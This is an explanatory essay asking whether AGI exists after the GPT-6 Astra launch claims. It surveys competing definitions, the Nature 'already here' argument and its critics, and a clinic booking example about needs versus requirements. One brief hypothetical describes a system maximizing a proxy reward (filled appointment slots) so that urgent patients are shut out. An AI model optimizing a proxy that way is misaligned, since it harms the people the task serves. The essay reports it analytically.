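# Does artificial general intelligence exist yet, and can an AI capture everything a person needs from software?

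## The two questions and the terms needed to discuss them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is as broadly competent as a human being. The term dates from 1997, and researchers have never agreed on its exact threshold. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

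The first question is whether they were right. The second is whether a machine, however capable, could capture everything a person needs from software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to assuming that AGI would do this in remarks at an Amazon Web Services conference. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports him saying that people with an idea that once needed a full team and several years will simply be able to build it. Brockman went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He listed the ability to learn from a person and "adapt to what your needs are" among the marks of "a real AI".

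### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's position is more qualified than his slogan, and it varies between reports. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), wrote that he believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that he told journalists the model qualifies. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he once expected. In the Stratechery interview, before the launch, he said that the AGI era had "in some ways" already begun. He would not tie it to one model, but said that the previous one, Astra or the next would cross most people's threshold.

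A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration by the company. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his answer from The New Stack, that AGI is a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term used to have legal weight because an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a clause that AGI would trigger, but Brockman pointed out that it no longer does.

Huang offered even less evidence. In his post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he congratulated OpenAI, mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and promised 400,000 more. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such announcement of the year and that he based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Between the two, he called the term effectively meaningless,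 according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang could still be right, but Nvidia sells the processors, which is a reason to want better evidence than his word.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed both men's statements. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold in either. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world but does not call it AGI. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). There seems to have been no formal declaration or retraction since. Neither appears in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, which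 covers a later joint appearance by Altman and Brockman, or in the Business Standard report, in which Altman promised that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe.

### Where the term comes from

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that people could use in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2026 paper, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book, by Goertzel and Pennachin, appeared in 2007. Under its definition, a system needed some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings, and the ability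 to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. That last condition resembles what researchers now call continual learning, which means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skills from experience after training has ended.

Legg and Goertzel wanted a contrast with narrow AI, typified by Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original aim, and that "AGI" was meant to bring it back. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as an insult. She says it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although many of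 the supposedly frivolous projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

The meaning of AGI has changed since then. Robots kept failing at physical tasks such as turning doorknobs and doing laundry, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI gradually dropped the physical world. AGI first came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Gubrud's wording has no such restriction. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes how the term has also become more demanding, with people now using "general" to mean "superhuman". He treats generality and superhuman ability as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. This distinction is awkward to apply to current systems because they have a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it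 in others.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Large language models underlie today's general-purpose AI. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers show it vast amounts of text, and often images and sound, and adjust the values until it predicts the next word well. Musser explains that to predict text well, a network has to learn a good deal about the world the text describes, as well as grammar. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

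A model on its own only turns input into output. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Axios reports that in OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Brockman told Stratechery that until recently, somebody had to write a special connector for each program an agent would operate, and many programs had nothing to connect to. With "computer use", the model reads the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can operate any program a person can.

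The harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Codex, OpenAI's product for programming, includes one. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long job reached that limit, earlier harnesses had the model summarise its work so far, which lost details such as why an attempted repair had failed. OpenAI says that in Codex, Astra can now keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search the earlier ones. The Stratechery interviewer wondered whether keeping notes is enough for AGI, or whether AGI would need a model that itself keeps learning. Brockman said that where the memory is stored is a detail.

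The distinction between a model and its harness matters when deciding what is intelligent. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from its surroundings and because people use the whole system. They concede that testers then credit the model with abilities that depend on its harness, much like concluding that a person becomes cleverer when handed a calculator.

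The harness can change a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. AGI Society discusses one benchmark on which Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Any claim about what "the AI" can do therefore needs to specify both the model and the harness.

### A receptionist asks for a booking program

Suppose the receptionist at a small clinic asks an AI agent for a program that lets patients book appointments online. This request may be all she ever tells the agent.

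A preference, by contrast, is a ranking of one option over another. A person's preference can be stated, shown in her choices or reached on reflection, and these versions need not agree. For example, she may say she prefers a calendar's week view to its day view, then spend all her time in the day view over the next two weeks. If asked again after that, she may give a third, more considered answer.

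What she needs may not appear in any of this. A need is something a person must have to avoid harm or to achieve an aim that matters to them, whether or not they want it or can name it. Suppose the phone rings all morning and patients with urgent complaints can't get through. She needs that line to be free, but she asked for online booking because another clinic has it.

A requirement is a statement of what a piece of software must do or be like, for instance that the program must never give two patients the same slot. A written requirement can record the receptionist's request faithfully and still miss her need. An implicit requirement is one that nobody writes down. For example, the receptionist knows that the nurse who vaccinates children comes in only on Tuesdays, but she would not think to mention it unless asked. Her tacit knowledge, which is what she knows how to do but cannot fully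 put into words, is even harder to capture. She can hear from a caller's voice that he should not wait until Thursday, but she could not write out the rule.

Software developers call the work of finding all this out elicitation. They interview people, watch them work and show them trial versions. OpenAI says Astra does some of this. According to the launch post, when instructions leave room for interpretation, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question if the answer could change the result; if nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but waits before making decisions with large consequences. Even if OpenAI's account of its own product is accurate, this approach fits the Tuesday nurse much better than the caller's voice, because asking a question is of limited use when the person can't answer it.

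Suppose now that the clinic wants the machine to choose between designs by itself. The machine needs a way to compare outcomes. The standard one is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number to represent what someone wants. The clinic might use the share of appointment slots that get filled. That number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the clinic actually wants. A program that maximizes it will leave no slot open for a patient who falls ill that morning.

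### Why the two questions come apart

Suppose the agent is excellent and overnight writes a secure, attractive booking site in four languages that meets every requirement on the list. Most of the clinic's patients are over seventy and keep phoning, so the line is as busy as before. Now suppose instead that most callers only want to check the time of an appointment they already have. A few dozen lines of code, with no AI in the program, would stop those calls by texting each patient the day before. If the busy line was the clinic's only problem, that program would fully meet its need.

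Human developers have human breadth of competence by definition, yet they too deliver programs that do not help. A system could therefore match people across the board and still leave the receptionist with a ringing telephone, so her disappointment would not prove that it falls short of AGI. Brockman's remark would connect the two questions, since by his informal criterion a system that cannot adapt to a person's needs is not yet AGI. But a system could adapt to a person's needs and still fall well short of capturing all of them.

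General ability surely helps with elicitation, which takes reasoning and an understanding of other people to do well. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition among the ten faculties they would test in a candidate for AGI. It is still unclear how much of the gap more ability can close, and whether any amount of ability could close all of it.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

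Conceptual argument can establish what follows from a definition of AGI or an account of what needs are. For example, if the receptionist's needs only take shape once she has a program in front of her, nobody could have discovered them beforehand, however skilled their questions. But argument alone cannot establish whether her needs are like that, or whether Astra meets a given definition of AGI.

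Controlled tests give systems, and ideally people, the same tasks under known conditions. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high score can show strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself establish a different category of intelligence. Mitchell has a similar worry about exams written for humans, because a machine that matches a person's score on the bar exam may not be able to do what that person can do. Burnell and colleagues find that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking) and social cognition.

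Evidence from real work is closer to what people care about, but it is less controlled, since results depend on the workplace and on who checks the output. Burnell and colleagues see tests and trials in deployment as complementary, because tests help explain failures and trials help predict economic effects. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so it is somewhat relevant that, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* observes, one of the company's own benchmarks of such work was missing from the launch. It also matters which system did the work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem in mathematics, but AGI Society points out that a different, more capable internal model produced it, so the proof is little evidence of what Astra can do.

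Experts can consider things that no test measures, but each uses their own definition of AGI, usually without stating it. Goertzel has been using Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. How much that counts against Astra being AGI depends on whether AGI is expected to do more than Goertzel can.

On the question of needs, mathematical proofs give the firmest but narrowest conclusions. A proof can show that no observer, however intelligent, could learn what a person wants from certain observations, but only if the person behaves as the proof assumes. Experiments with users drop those assumptions and measure how many hidden requirements a system uncovers, or how often it predicts a choice correctly. The experimenter must already know the right answers to score the system, so these studies are most informative about needs that somebody has managed to write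 down. Evidence from deployed products is hard to interpret because there are no known right answers to check it against. If a clinic is still using its booking program a year later, the receptionist may be content with it, or she may have gone back to a paper diary for urgent cases.

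## What the definitions of AGI require, and the argument that it is already here

Neither Brockman nor Huang offered a definition of AGI, but researchers have proposed dozens. The four that have shaped most of the debate measure different things, so a system can satisfy one and fail another.

### Four definitions and what would prove each one met

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote the most mathematical definition, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Intelligence, they wrote, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned the sentence into a formula:

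$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent under test, $\pi$, is a rule for picking the next action given everything that has happened so far. Each $\mu$ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It might simulate noughts and crosses, a maze or a stock market. $E$ is the set of all such environments a computer could simulate. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of the weighted rewards.

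The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The agent does not know in advance which environment it faces, so it has to learn from what it observes. A program that can only play chess would score close to zero, since chess is one environment among infinitely many.

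Nobody can calculate this score. You can find a short program that produces an environment, but to be sure of $K(\mu)$ you would have to confirm that no shorter program does the same. In general you can't, because some of the shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones will. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) quotes Legg and Hutter's admission that "various practical challenges" kept the formula from being a usable test. The formula also has no pass mark, so even if someone could compute it, it would rank Astra against a person without settling whether Astra is an AGI.

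OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this to mean that employers would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job, which he thought was clearly false in early 2026. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, tasks or wages, or whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, AGI needs very capable robots. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess whether an AI meets the definition, because the list of tasks would never stop growing. That seems too pessimistic, since hiring decisions would be informative even without a complete list.

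In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid of performance and generality.

| Performance level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its competitors |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
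| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

A system belongs in the last column only if it performs at the given level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Systems are compared with skilled people because, as Todd points out, employers do not hire people at random. Earlier uses of "AGI" mostly correspond to the competent level. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper still placed the best systems at the emerging level, and he agreed. He thought they were worse than almost anyone at projects lasting more than a few days, at dealing with scammers and at learning from experience over more than about a week. Astra came out several months later,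 so some of his examples may be out of date.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, rather than performance on them. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much it practiced and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten attempts and the other after ten million. Under this definition, the first is more intelligent. Chollet argues that skill alone reveals little about a system, because a developer can produce skill at any one task with enough data or built-in knowledge. Proof of AGI would then be a system that learns tasks its developers never prepared it for about as efficiently as people do. The ARC-AGI series of benchmarks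 is designed to test this ability.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones judged the claim under five families of definition and got different verdicts. It passed only under the definition based on task performance. It failed under the Levels grid, Chollet's definition and a psychometric definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares a system with a well-educated adult ability by ability. He could not decide under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his results are better evidence that the definitions conflict than of how Astra would fare.

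### The case for dropping the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the disagreement has made the term useless. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When every AI system was narrow, the cloud was far away, and people could point towards it without saying which part they meant. Today's systems are inside it, because they meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. If abilities had improved evenly, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but they have improved unevenly, so long gaps between meeting one definition and meeting another are likely. Toner would rather people named the milestone they care about, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

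This is good advice for anyone making a forecast, but the question "Is this AGI?" may still have an answer once the speaker has picked a definition.

A more basic complaint is that general intelligence may not be a single thing. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called the concept meaningless, though he exempts *g*, the statistical factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes an assumption behind much talk of AGI that intelligences form a line, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above. A system that is strong in some areas and weak in others has no obvious place on that line. One can still ask whether it reaches some minimum in every area, as the Levels grid nearly does, but the answer depends on which areas are listed.

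Aguilera Briones attributes the trouble to the value judgment in the word "intelligence". In the 1950s, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. Competent speakers never stop disputing how to apply these terms because applying them is partly a way of praising something. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's marks of such concepts in "intelligence". The concept expresses approval, it has many components, new cases can change it, and people who disagree about it know that others use it differently. He does not claim that it has every mark, and he leaves open whether the disputants agree on a best example of intelligence. He predicts only that evidence about capabilities will not end the dispute by itself. He adds that whoever sets the definition also decides when a company can announce AGI, which affects share prices and regulation.

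Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, reject the obvious exemplar of general intelligence, the human being. People call humans general, they say, because an ordinary adult can do many varied things and because humanity as a whole can train its members for any speciality. They consider both reasons circular, because both measure generality by the tasks humans happen to do. For example, they argue that humans are bad at chess and that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history, is good only by human standards, since he loses to programs that are not hard to write.

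Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that they had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain, he argued, could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the AI learns.

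Goldfeder and colleagues are right that humans are not universal problem-solvers, but few people who call humans general mean that they can solve every problem, just as a general hospital does not treat every disease. The no-free-lunch theorem also weighs all problems equally, whereas Legg and Hutter give most of the weight to simple ones. Superhuman adaptable intelligence still refers to every task humans can do and sets a higher standard for each, so it looks more like a demanding definition of AGI than an alternative. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined. Their argument that speed of learning is easier to measure than competence at everything, which Chollet also makes, survives these objections.

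Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, regards any claim of AGI as undefined until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of time, computing power and data. The familiar one-line definitions leave these out. "Human-level" does not specify which human or which tasks, and "able to solve any problem" includes problems that Turing showed no computer can solve. Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile, since an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer qualifies.

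The fragility result is modest when only a few tasks change. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the new mix of tasks differs from the old in 1% of cases, the average score can fall by at most 0.01, so only a system that barely passed would stop counting as AGI. Changing every task slightly is more dangerous, because the system might fail all the changed versions. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, but testers could still establish with high confidence that one particular system handles a stated set of tasks.

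### The argument in Nature

Well before Astra, prominent researchers claimed that AGI had arrived. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that ChatGPT and similar models had already achieved the most important parts of it. Hanna and Bender criticized the article as hype on their podcast. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, made a more detailed case in an invited comment in *Nature* in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* concludes that by reasonable standards it does.

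The argument that AGI is already here starts from a common informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, of "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It assumes that humans have general intelligence and sets no exact threshold. People can recognise clear cases without one, such as a human being, who plainly has general intelligence, or a pocket calculator, which lacks it.

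Next, they drop requirements that no human could meet. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California San Diego, lists four things they consider unnecessary: perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking, and superhuman ability. They do require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas.

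The central step is an inference from behaviour. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do and from the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at mathematical olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judge that the best models have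 reached the expert tier. They conclude that we should credit these models with general intelligence, since we credit people with it on much weaker evidence. They were writing about the models of early 2026, so any progress since then strengthens their case.

The rest of the article deals with objections, and the replies to it concentrate on whether these answers work.

### Can behaviour show intelligence?

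The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, uses an old thought experiment to argue against inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A machine that searched an enormous look-up table containing a suitable reply to every possible conversation would give the same answers as an intelligent person, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that intelligence can't consist in behaviour. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, Maudlin argues, we also rely on knowing that a human brain produced it. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that people have been filling the shelves with imitations.

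Maudlin is right that intelligence is more than producing the right outputs. Chen and colleagues can accept this, because they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and evidence can be strong without being conclusive. The lookup table is also an implausible explanation of what a language model does. An alphabet of 30 characters allows more than 10^1,400 messages of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A model that answers new questions well has to exploit regularities instead of storing every reply. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being bigger than the universe. But this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he needed to show.

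In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) tries to supply the missing reason. He argues that we have no explanation for human cognitive behaviour other than understanding, whereas engineers know how language models work, and text prediction is enough to explain what the models do. He would accept AGI only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain.

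This sets a test that humans might fail. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of cells and signals, that would not show that people were unintelligent. "Predicting text" also describes what training rewards, not what the network learned to do in order to predict well. Bergen, a co-author, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Chen and colleagues can therefore answer Vannacci, but without such an account they can't easily rule out that the models rely on some shallow method that will fail in other situations.

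Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise this worry in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They think Chen and colleagues confuse success on tests with the flexibility that AGI originally meant. Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a benchmark, and the model may then do badly when conditions change slightly. Similar behaviour can also come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else.

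Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same classifications as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

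Parts of this reply are unconvincing. Chen and colleagues use the Turing test only as their lowest tier and do not base their case on it. The claim that AGI had a stable meaning until recently is also doubtful, since a survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Some of the economic studies that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems. And a difference in process does not count against Chen and colleagues' argument, because they say that intelligence need not work in the human way.

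The news experiment is harder to dismiss, because a failure to respond to uncertainty is a fact about behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. Yet a commenter at Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her errors would probably cluster there. If models can't do this, they lack an ability that matters in most jobs, and olympiad medals don't make up for it. Newer models may have improved, and tests can establish whether they have.

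### Bodies and goals

Critics have long argued that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues call this a bias that people apply only to machines. They argue that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds this hard to reconcile with their definition. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, and controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien could be extremely intelligent and still not meet the definition. The definition already uses humans as the standard, so it is odd to accuse others of bias for doing the same.

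The paper can remove the contradiction. Its definition covers only cognitive tasks, and only almost all of them, so it can classify motor control as non-cognitive or treat it as an exception. It also presents the definition as a starting point, to be refined by considering cases from Einstein to aliens and oracles. But "almost all" gives no reason to leave out motor control in particular, and the paper would have to withdraw its charge of bias against people who draw the line elsewhere. The remaining claim about cognitive work is defensible, but narrower than what Gubrud had in mind in 1997.

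Will Conner, also at Daily Nous, doubts that the critics cared about limbs. He takes them to mean that general intelligence needs feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it, and Hawking had both. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again also gets such feedback, so Chen and colleagues have a partial answer, at least for work done on a computer.

But some experience never reaches the computer. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide for reasons of policy or politics and then write opinions that mention only legal doctrine, and the models learn from the opinions. Another commenter suggests that this is ignorance and not a lack of intelligence, but Leiter answers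 that it makes the models less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. The commenter seems to be right, since a brilliant newcomer to the law would make the same mistake, though the newcomer could learn how judges actually decide by working for one for a year.

Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not form independent goals and typically act only when a user gives them a task, but they argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. In their example, the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers any question accurately but only when asked, would still be intelligent. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate issue.

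A contributor to Leiter Reports objects that general intelligence has to cope with new situations, where nobody has specified the task. He argues that a system that can't decide what is worth doing is only a versatile instrument, and the general intelligence belongs to whoever directs it. Another contributor answers that models already set their own subgoals while working on a problem and go back to them after a dead end. He says companies could build systems that choose their own goals, but prefer predictable products.

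The ability to set subgoals seems to be enough for most purposes. An accountant whose employer sets all her objectives is no less intelligent for it, provided she can work out what they involve in an unfamiliar case. Chen and colleagues can therefore answer the objection as it applies to intelligence, but their answer doesn't work for every definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous" systems, so the Oracle of Delphi would not qualify, however good its answers were.

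### Which human, and how fast a learner?

Another contributor to Leiter Reports objects that the authors set the bar low when it suits them. They excuse a model from matching number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, because no single person does both. Yet the model has far more memory and data than any person, so one might expect more of it. He compares their method to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its path against a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

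One possible reply is that the *Nature* article asks whether a system has general intelligence, not whether it uses its resources well. But the article's conclusion depends heavily on its choice of comparison. It measures a model against one individual, who is incompetent at most professions, while the Levels grid uses the much harder standard of skilled people at each task. *Turing cycles*, a short blog reply to the article, points to a related slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for something close to superintelligence. The answer to the article's question is then yes in one sense and no in another.

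Comparing a model with an individual would be fairer if the model could learn as the individual does. Critics note that a child picks up a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that learning slowly does not make a system less intelligent, just as a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equal at chess, but most people would call the fast learner more intelligent and would choose that player for a tournament of unfamiliar games. The analogy works if intelligence means skill already acquired, but Chollet rejects that definition.

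On this point, nothing in the argument that AGI is already here would satisfy someone who shares Chollet's view. One possible reply is that the slow part of learning happens before release, and that a trained model often needs only a few examples in its instructions to handle a new kind of problem. How far this ability extends is an empirical question. A person who can't do a job today can usually learn it by doing it and still know it next year, so a model that matches her on an exam may fall well behind her over her first few months at work.

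## Controlled tests of general ability and of learning

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with people one mental ability at a time. It gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, zero out of ten for retaining what it learns from one day to the next, an ability an employee would need to keep a job for long. The ARC Prize Foundation has since built a test of how quickly a system learns unfamiliar games, and Astra's results on it are probably the best experimental evidence so far for calling any system an AGI.

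### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to the *Nature* article, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence that the test is based on.

Psychologists developed that theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), by giving people many different mental tests over about a century and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. They treat each group of tests as measuring one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch, kept ten others, and gave each 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

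| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
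| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total score doubled between the two models, but the memory storage score stayed at zero. Memory storage has four points for linking new pieces of information, such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week, three for remembering the gist of a story or film, and three for exact recall, as with a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this lack of memory to amnesia, because the user has to explain everything again in each conversation.

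The framework describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions, and anyone can grade a system on them by hand, so two graders could give the same model different totals. The weights are somewhat arbitrary, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. For example, moving a mouse pointer quickly earns one point, the same as planning. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists developed CHC theory long before anyone wanted a verdict on AI, whereas the adapted tests, the weights and the pass mark are recent choices. The pass mark is also higher than the definition suggests, because a perfect score requires mastery of every ability on the list, including keeping a beat, which many people with degrees can't do.

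Nobody seems to have published a score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original figures. The 57% therefore describes the AI of 2025, and Astra could do much better.

### What one zero does to an average

A total of 57 sounds like a little over halfway to AGI. Whether it is depends on how one combines the ten scores. As percentages of the points available, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds them up and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

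$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10} = 57$$

$$\sqrt[10]{90\times100\times100\times70\times40\times0\times40\times40\times60\times30} = 0$$

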